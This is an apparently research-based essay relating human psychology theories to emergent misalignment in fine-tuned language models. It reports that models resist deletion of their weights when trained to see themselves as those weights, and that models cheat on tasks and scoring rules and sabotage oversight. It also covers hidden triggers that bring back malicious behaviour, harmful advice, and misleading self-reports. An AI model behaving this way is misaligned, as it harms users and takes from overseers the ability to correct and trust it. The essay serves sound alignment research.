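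Li and colleagues have another argument against a general evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the harmfulness of an answer had no consistent relationship with the prompt's distance from the insecure-code data. But this comparison covers only four models, and in one of them the relationship was as strong after the instruction as after fine-tuning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar persona features in four open-weight models. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers derived from them did. This may be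 because the assistant itself gives the bad answer in a question-and-answer format, although Vetter and colleagues think the phrasing of model-written text may also matter.

### Reversing the change

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the insecure-code model on good examples. After 35 steps with four examples of secure code each, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Using correct health advice instead for the same number of steps reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the insecure-code data had nothing to do with health. So the recovery spread from one subject to others, much as the misalignment had.

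Light retraining seems to suppress the broad misbehaviour more than it undoes the original training. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Some other kinds of misaligned answer also remained above their original level after 180 steps.

Retraining seems to have mostly worked when Dubiński and colleagues used much more good data, up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the usual questions, but still made up 0.41% of answers when the prompt asked for a Python template.

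Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious doubt in *An Emergent Mirage*. They put models through repeated cycles of bad and good fine-tuning, and found that rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. Much of the apparent recovery in their experiments therefore came from a superficial difference between the good and bad examples. This may not be true of Wang and colleagues' result, but somebody should repeat their experiment with good and bad examples of equal length.

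### How the models describe themselves

If a misaligned model has taken on a malicious character, it might also describe itself as malicious. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code.

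At each stage, the researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on three measures. They gave the models 320 provocative prompts, collected ten answers to each, and scored the most harmful one. They also had the models choose between harmless and harmful intentions in imagined situations, and rate themselves on traits such as honest or dishonest. Before any fine-tuning, the models scored close to zero on all three.

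| Measure | Trivia: after bad data | Trivia: after retraining | Code: after bad data | Code: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rating as misaligned | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with stated intentions and 0.79 with self-ratings. These high correlations largely reflect the difference between models with and without bad training. As the table shows, retraining on correct trivia removed about 90% of the stated harmful intentions but only about 40% of the harmfulness, so a developer who relied on the models' descriptions of themselves would have thought them safer than they were.

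Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned separate versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted it better. The versions trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet the security and legal versions gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 97% and 92% of the test prompts, as often as the versions that chose the misaligned description.

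Weckauff and colleagues also showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. When its own answer was very harmful, the financial version picked it 99% of the time, but the insecure-code version did so only 14% of the time. The insecure-code version picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless.

The two studies' results conflict less than their headline claims do. On the 0-to-1 scale of self-rated misalignment, Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code, security and legal versions scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Vaugrante and colleagues' insecure-code models scored 0.36. In both studies, training on insecure code moved the self-ratings part of the way towards "misaligned", but when the models had to choose, they mostly chose the harmless option.

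Even the models that describe themselves accurately may not have examined their own behaviour. A model playing a malicious assistant would call itself malicious because that fits the role, just as giving malicious advice does. Weckauff and colleagues' preliminary analysis of activations suggests that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-rating are almost unrelated, so fine-tuning could easily change a model's behaviour without changing its self-rating, or the reverse. Whatever the explanation, the security and legal versions show that a model can misbehave broadly without describing itself as bad.

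### Damage to the model's characters

Costa and Vicente explain part of the change differently. They propose that bad fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart, and they call this damage persona-model collapse. A damaged model might give malicious answers because it no longer clearly separates the assistant role from harmful ones, even if fine-tuning hasn't selected a particular harmful role.

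To test this, they had models answer 30 questions about morality while playing 100 different characters, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas. The models answered each question ten times in each role, on a scale from 0 to 5. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were either 0 or 5 rose from 19% before fine-tuning to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers to the same question in the same role also became less stable.

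General damage from fine-tuning accounts for some of this, because training on secure code had similar effects. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%. Across the four models, the measure of stability fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. That measure is the inverse of the average variation between repeated answers, so variation rose to roughly four times its original level after insecure code and two and a half times after secure code. Most of the loss of stability therefore occurred with either kind of training, though insecure code made it worse.

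The models hadn't simply become less capable. None showed a clear loss on a test of general knowledge, and all three versions of GPT-4o got every answer right in a simple task with the same answer format. Costa and Vicente also examined Qwen3's internal representations of 1,000 characters. In the last layer, the characters effectively differed along 10.5% fewer directions after training on insecure code than in the original model. The effect was small and uneven in most other layers, and the result comes from one training run of each kind.

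One of Costa and Vicente's findings does not fit the word "collapse" well. After training on insecure code, the differences between the characters' average answers grew by 70% on average, but they should have shrunk if the model could no longer tell the characters apart. Costa and Vicente attribute the growth to the shift towards extreme answers. That is plausible, and it suggests that the characters became cruder and less stable rather than merging into one.

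Costa and Vicente also found that the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when playing toxic characters, while most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, still rated both highly. A simple switch to a villain doesn't explain this difference. They accept that a shift towards a malicious character and damage to the characters in general can happen together. Given how well the persona directions predict and control misaligned answers, the damage is more likely to add to the persona explanation than to replace it.

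### When training stays narrow

Whether fine-tuning on bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour depends partly on the amount and proportion of bad data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the code examples were insecure, but for bad health advice 25% was enough. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, before any misaligned answers appeared. Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures produced plenty of misaligned answers to code-like prompts, so some training that seems to have only narrow effects has probably caused broad misalignment that remains hidden.

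How far the training spreads also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it didn't become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. If the users in the training examples say they want insecure code for teaching purposes, models trained on that same code mostly behave well on ordinary questions. Some training examples also do more harm than others, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that the most harmful ones differ from model to model.

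Researchers can force the training to stay narrow. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites work that did so by adding a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The penalty discourages the fine-tuned model from drifting from the original, so it can learn the bad task without becoming generally misaligned. Ordinary fine-tuning tends not to produce this narrow solution. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports one proposed reason, that the broad solution is easier for the training procedure to reach.

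Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for narrow solutions, in which a model learns the bad task equally well but behaves better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. Misalignment also varied between test questions, and the model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get worse answers.

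The choice of model may matter most of all. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models with public weights on 13 bad datasets. They tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each kind, they calculated how much of the possible increase had occurred:

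change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with most models between 0.2 and 0.31. Larger models weren't consistently more or less susceptible.

The two newest models changed least, which might mean that recent models are more resistant. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method altered the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have been less effective on it. Gemma-4-31B, the other new model, had an average change of only 0.079 but a change of 0.425 in deception. Its misbehaviour spread to new subjects but not to most other kinds of misbehaviour.

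Such differences are easy to miss with the eight questions that most studies have used since the original experiment. In these eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, yet it increased discrimination by an average of 0.18 on the scale above. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

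All these rates come from models with public weights or from older closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini). Susceptibility varies so much between models that these rates are a poor guide to how the strongest current systems would respond to the same training.

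## Which explanations predict broad change and which predict narrow carryover

To apply these explanations to a language model, we have to decide what counts as its first act. The obvious candidate is the bad output in its training data, such as 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The later behavior is how the model responds to other prompts after training. The comparison is loose because nobody follows a small request with a larger one, but each explanation still suggests how far the change should spread.

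| Explanation | What training would have to leave behind | Where bad behaviour should then appear |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception, broad self-label | "I am malicious" | Any subject, with any user |
| Self-perception, narrow self-label | "I write insecure code" | Coding tasks |
| Consistency with an image | A tendency to match an image the model already has | Wherever the image applies |
| Commitment | A promise or an unfinished task | The same task |
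| Norm activation | A rule such as "harmful answers are wanted here" | Wherever the rule seems to apply |
| Availability | Bad answers that come easily | Prompts that resemble the training examples |
| Trust | A better opinion of certain users | Requests from those users |

A broad self-label predicts emergent misalignment most directly. A model that represented itself as malicious might well advise an unhappy wife to have her husband killed. A narrower label, such as "I write insecure code," would not explain that advice.

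Norm activation could predict either broad change or narrow carryover, depending on how general the rule is. Consistency with an image could also predict either, but before the bad training these models have the image of a harmless assistant, so consistency should make them resist the examples. Something else would have to change the image first.

The other accounts predict narrow carryover. A model starts each new conversation without a promise or an unfinished task. Trust fits worst, because the users in the insecure-code data are the victims, and a better opinion of them would be a reason to treat them well. Availability explains Li and colleagues' finding that prompts closer to the training data draw more harmful answers, but not why practice at writing security flaws would bring murder to mind.

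None of the accounts, as psychologists usually state them, predicts Dubiński and colleagues' finding that a narrow trigger, such as a Python template, sets off misbehaviour on all sorts of subjects. A person like this would be decent at home and at work but lie, steal and pick fights whenever he met his old school friends. Dolinski's version of self-perception comes closest, because in it a similar request reminds people of the earlier act, and they then draw a broad conclusion about themselves.

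### An excuse for writing insecure code

Self-perception theory also predicts that an outside reason for an act will weaken its effect. The original emergent-misalignment experiment included a good test of this. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the users' messages so that each one asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the answers no longer implied malicious intentions.

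Having an excuse prevented broader changes in the models' behavior, but Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained with the teaching requests still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without them.

This result is much clearer than those from people. In Burger's comparison, payment lowered later agreement by about 12 points, but an expectation of more money could explain that. In the 2024 replication, taking away people's freedom to refuse made no difference to their attitudes. In GPT-4o, the teaching requests cut misaligned answers from about 20% to almost none. External justification seems to reduce carryover more in language models than in people, the original subject of the theory.

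However, the excuse also changes the act. Signing a petition is the same act whether or not the signer is paid, but giving a teacher the flawed code she asked for is helpful, while slipping flaws into an unsuspecting user's program is sabotage. Any account in which the model learns what kind of character would write such an answer therefore predicts the same result. The control does rule out the idea that insecure code harms a model regardless of who asked for it and why.

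The teaching excuse also works less well than it first appeared to. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching data. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the user said they were preparing class materials and had a legitimate purpose. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, at 0.3%. Self-perception theory doesn't predict the effect, because mentioning the class should make the excuse more salient.

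### Instructions that call for the bad output

In inoculation prompting, which extends this idea, developers add an instruction calling for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. In a simple case, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals.

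They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of three kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers written to exploit a scoring rule, and odd preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Broad misalignment almost disappeared in all three cases, but the models kept the narrow habits.

The meaning of the instruction matters. A specific instruction mentioning that the model's code often had subtle errors also worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), likewise found that irrelevant instructions, such as one about a programming language, worked much worse than instructions to cheat.

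The method also seems to work outside small experiments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, where the misalignment came from models learning to cheat on tasks.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is much more like a label than an external justification. It accounts for the bad output but is a poor excuse for it. In Kraut's experiment, people who refused to donate and were called uncharitable later gave less. If labels affected models as they seemed to affect those people, the instruction should have made the models worse.

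Inoculation can work without an order or an excuse. Tan and colleagues trained a small model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob", then used those words for inoculation. They worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, though a similar attempt with "You are Alice" and capital letters was less successful. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses no words, and instead brings out the unwanted trait during training with a removable set of extra weights. This also strongly suppressed the trait afterwards, although the model learned less of what the researchers wanted.

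Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism. Fine-tuning changes a model more when the training answer is more surprising, meaning that the model gave it a lower probability. The usual measure of surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability. An insecure answer with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. If an instruction raises the probability to 90%, the surprise falls to 0.1, and the training has little left to change. On this view, an excuse works only because it makes the bad answer more likely, and an insult or a name can do the same.

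Wichers and colleagues have some evidence for this. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, and how well it inoculated. The two measures correlated at 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the instructions brought out no cheating but still inoculated. Perhaps surprise isn't the whole explanation, or perhaps the instructions raised the probability of cheating from, say, one in a million to one in a thousand, which would reduce the surprise without showing up in a sample of answers.

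### Whether the instruction only ties the behaviour to a context

The less favourable explanation of inoculation is that the model still learns to be malicious, but shows this only when something like the training instruction is present.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated small Qwen models against five kinds of bad advice. The share of misaligned answers was 1.2% with no instruction and 48.1% with the training instruction restored. Some of that increase is presumably obedience, since the instruction is to be malicious.

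Obedience can't explain what Dubiński and colleagues found. Their inoculated GPT-4.1 models also misbehaved when the instruction was "You are a direct, honest assistant". That instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked its name in the format of the training examples, the model almost never said Hitler without an instruction, and nearly always did with the original one. It also said Hitler in a substantial share of answers when given instructions with the opposite meaning.

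Kwon and colleagues can partly explain why such different instructions work. They compared each instruction with the training context by the similarity of the text and by the similarity of the activations it produced in the model. For misalignment in the smaller model, activation similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the strength of the trigger, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. In a second test, where the suppressed habit was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. The researchers chose the layer that predicted best, which inflates the activation correlations, but probably not enough to account for the gap in the second test.

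Varying the wording doesn't prevent the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used several training instructions built around an invented word. Telling the finished model that it was in "quarantine" still raised its misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on the kind of task it was trained on, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others.

A tie to a context can't be the whole explanation. The placebo instruction also appeared in every training example, so it marked the context just as reliably, but it didn't work. And if training had tied everything to the instruction, removing the instruction should have removed the insecure code along with the malice, but the insecure code stayed. This second argument may not hold generally, because *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke in which fixed instructions could make wanted traits conditional too.

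Stated reasons seem to help a little in their own right. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an instruction that asked for them. When they put the instruction back, 18.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% if the training examples included written reasoning, which could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer. Training on answers from the same reasoning model with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%, so about four fifths of the improvement came without any stated reasons.

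The payment experiments can't distinguish these readings in people. The participants Burger and Caldwell paid may have just learned to help when they were offered a dollar, so it would have been useful to include a condition that offered them another dollar.

### How training differs from doing a favour

A partial excuse matters much less when a model trains on thousands of examples than when a person in a foot-in-the-door experiment grants one small request. In the earlier calculation, a malicious character ten times as likely as the usual assistant to write each insecure answer reached a weight of 50% after three examples. If an excuse cuts that ratio to 1.1, the weight still reaches 50% after 73 of the 6,000 examples. Either an excuse must be almost perfect to prevent broad change, or fine-tuning doesn't add up evidence this way. The second is more likely, given how often misaligned models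 still behave well.

In most of these experiments, the model also hasn't done anything itself. Somebody else wrote the insecure code, and an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, made the model more likely to produce it. This training doesn't require the model to observe its own behavior and infer anything from it. Self-perception theory needs an observer who notices the act, and it is hard to say who that would be here.

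If models learned about themselves from their actions, they would presumably learn more from answers they had written themselves. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that either it or a Qwen model had written under the same instruction. With the instruction back in place, training on its own answers led to less misalignment on unrelated questions than training on Qwen's (11.6% against 21.6%). The instruction had already given the model an outside reason for its answers, so this isn't a fair test of self-perception theory. The result fits the surprise account well, since a model's own answers are less surprising to it.

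Narrow training can also change a model broadly because the model learned characters from human text, and those characters' vices tend to go together. Nobody would conclude from liking bad recorder music that he was evil, yet when Tan and colleagues trained models on such odd tastes, the models showed some emergent misalignment. Odd tastes may be statistically associated in text with hostile or trollish characters, or the training may have disturbed the assistant's usual character more generally.

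### Self-descriptions as a cause

Vaugrante and colleagues found that models with emergent misalignment often rate themselves as more harmful, and that the ratings fall again after retraining. This would be expected if a self-label caused the misbehaviour, but also if the label were just another effect of the training. Researchers could never settle which explanation is right for people, partly because they can't assign someone a self-image at random, but they can come close to doing so with models.

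In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, another that it was the running process, and others that they were a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. The statements contained no wishes, values or plans. They then proposed to end one of these things and keep the rest.

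The versions that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for versions that identified with the running process and only 8 for those that identified with the goal. Resistance to ending the things a version did not identify with mostly fell. So a self-description can change what a model chooses, at least in imagined situations, and the change matches the description fairly closely.

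This supports the second half of the self-perception account, that self-labels affect conduct. It doesn't support the first half, because Hao and Ho supplied the labels, as Kraut did. It also suggests that a label has to be broad to have broad effects, since "I am my weights" didn't make the models generally defiant.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, come closer to testing the whole chain. They asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. Nearly all did no better than chance at telling their own summaries of news articles from another model's. Tagade and colleagues conclude that the training breaks up the model's usual character and doesn't install a coherent bad one.

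A scattered identity fits poorly with self-perception theory, which needs a new self-label definite enough to guide behaviour. But another of their results fits Bem's claim about weak inner cues better than Burger and Guadagno's studies of students did. They trained two models on random answers to the question of which summary the model had written, and these models became more misaligned when they were also trained on bad data. Training on random answers may simply damage a model, though. The right comparison would be a model trained on random answers to a question unrelated to itself.

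Training models to recognise their own summaries before exposing them to the bad data gave some protection against it. This was the most consistent of the harmless kinds of training tested, though not always the best. When used after the bad data, it worked about as well as the others. In GPT-4.1, self-recognition training, correct medical advice, correct financial advice and general-knowledge questions each reduced the average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08.

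In the most suggestive experiment, mixing the original model's descriptions of itself into the bad training data reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 more than mixing in the same amount of ordinary helpful conversation. Misalignment may therefore spread partly through changes in the model's self-description, though this result comes from one model and one dataset, the odd tastes. Tagade and colleagues' methods worked less well on GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, and that model still answered "Who are you?" normally. So emergent misalignment may involve the self-description in some cases and not in others.

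### Inferring a role, or simulating a character

A more situational explanation, sometimes called contextual role inference, is that the model treats the bad examples as a sign of what its trainers want. An actor given a script full of cruel lines will assume he is playing the villain and improvise accordingly, without concluding that he himself is cruel. The closest explanation for human behavior is norm activation, especially the kind of norm in DeJong's experiments, where people learned what others normally do.

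The role-playing explanation fits the teaching control, because the role there is a helpful teacher's assistant. It also explains why reasoning models sometimes mention playing a "bad boy" persona and, if the model needs only a new cue, why a little good data can restore good behaviour. But Rao and colleagues traced much of the rapid recovery in their own experiments to the length of the answers. A role should also end when its cues are gone, yet emergently misaligned models keep misbehaving in new conversations that contain none of them. Any inference about the role must therefore be stored in the weights, which makes it hard to distinguish from a lasting disposition.

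Supporters of role inference also predict more misalignment when training examples conflict more plainly with what the model learned before. That would be a useful test if someone specified the amount of conflict in advance. Otherwise, supporters can count even a taste for recorder solos as a conflict by arguing that good assistants like popular things, which makes role inference as hard to refute as self-perception.

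The simulator reading dispenses with the inference about what trainers want. On this view, whatever a model writes, it is imitating one of the characters it learned from human text. Training it as an assistant makes a narrow range of helpful characters much more likely, but the others remain. In symbols:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(answer | character, prompt)

The sum runs over all the characters the model can imitate. Fine-tuning on insecure code and changing the prompt both change the first factor, P(character | prompt). Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 90% insecure code. If a bad character always gave misaligned answers and a good one never did, the bad character's probability in that model would be under 0.4% on ordinary questions and 25% with a Python template.

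The persona explanation accounts for both the broad misbehaviour and the narrow trigger, while the psychological explanations do not. It doesn't require the model to observe itself, and it treats the model's description of itself as something else the character would say. The persona features that Wang and colleagues found are what we would expect if this explanation were right.

The simulator explanation also has weaknesses. It is easy to name a suitable character after seeing the results, and emergent misalignment surprised most researchers even though the simulator idea was already several years old. A supporter can fairly answer that few people had tried to derive predictions from it. A more specific difficulty is that documents about villains didn't reliably make models misbehave in Vetter and colleagues' experiments. They should have if making villains more familiar were enough. Bad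 answers from the assistant itself worked better, which slightly favours something like self-perception. But the simulator explanation can also account for this result, because a story about a villain doesn't indicate who is speaking when a user asks a question.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Some psychologists have tested consistency effects in models within a single conversation. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution, and then rate Putin while ignoring the essay. In their second study, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular kind of essay in some conversations. In others, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to them. Each group had 150 conversations, and the ratings are in standard deviations.

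| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Lehr and colleagues accept that an essay can influence what a model writes next simply because the model continues the text in front of it. They argue that this wouldn't explain the effect of choice, and that GPT-4o therefore has something that works like a human self. Differences in essay quality didn't explain the effect of choice either.

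Most of the effect doesn't require the assistant to have a self. Compared with an essay on the normal distribution, a pro-Putin essay the assistant was told to write raised the rating by 0.95, and one it "chose" to write raised it by 1.24. The corresponding shifts for the hostile essays were 0.81 and 1.09, so about three quarters of the shift occurred without any choice. The rest may also come from the text, because a conversation in which the assistant picks the favourable essay reads like one with an assistant who favours Putin.

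Choice had no such effect on people in the 2024 replication. GPT-4o matched the textbook result more closely than people did, which suggests that it learned the pattern from text about psychology. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), on classic psychological effects in AI agents, warns that new test materials rule out word-for-word recall but not a more abstract memory of what an experiment should show. Lehr and colleagues stand by their interpretation. Their reply to a critique by Cummins and colleagues, cited in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), calls GPT's dissonance "both irrational and alarmingly humanlike" in its title.

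Whoever is right, this is a different kind of change from emergent misalignment. Writing the essay does not change GPT-4o's weights. The essay stays in the context while the model gives its ratings, as if a person still had the petition she signed in front of her when the next caller rang. A new conversation starts without the essay. The questions were also about the same man as the essay, so the experiment shows situational carryover at most.

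### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The most direct test would block the change in self-description and leave the training examples alone. Researchers could find the directions in a model's activations that determine how it rates itself, and remove them throughout fine-tuning on insecure code. Removing persona-related directions during fine-tuning has already eliminated broad misalignment in one model, but those directions may encode both the character's behaviour and its self-description. Weckauff and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that the two can be separated. If the model still became broadly misaligned while its self-ratings stayed normal, then broad misalignment would not require a self-label that the model can report. If the misalignment disappeared, researchers would need to check that removing the same number of random directions didn't have the same effect,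 and that the model had still learned to write insecure code.

The opposite experiment would give a model the self-label without the acts. Tagade and colleagues came close to this when they trained the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by a misaligned copy. The original became slightly more misaligned than the copy, mainly in tests of what it would do as an agent. This result is hard to interpret because models can pick up traits from each other's text even when the text is about something else. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers produced by an owl-loving copy of itself, and it then named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time instead of 10%. Having people write the self-descriptions would avoid this problem. Some models could get broad ones ("I don't care whether I hurt people") and others narrow ones ("my code often has security flaws"). Self-perception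 theory implies that the first group should misbehave much more widely than the second.

A third experiment would test whether excuses matter apart from making the insecure answers less surprising. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" makes insecure code likely without excusing it, while "This program will only ever run on a computer with no network connection" excuses it somewhat without requesting it. Researchers could measure how probable each of many such instructions makes the insecure answers, then compare instructions that match on probability but differ in how good an excuse they offer. Better excuses should still reduce the spread of bad behaviour if excuses matter in their own right, but make no difference if only surprise matters. The tests afterwards would have to include prompts that resemble the training instructions, since they could otherwise miss a model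 that had merely learned to behave badly when given the excuse.
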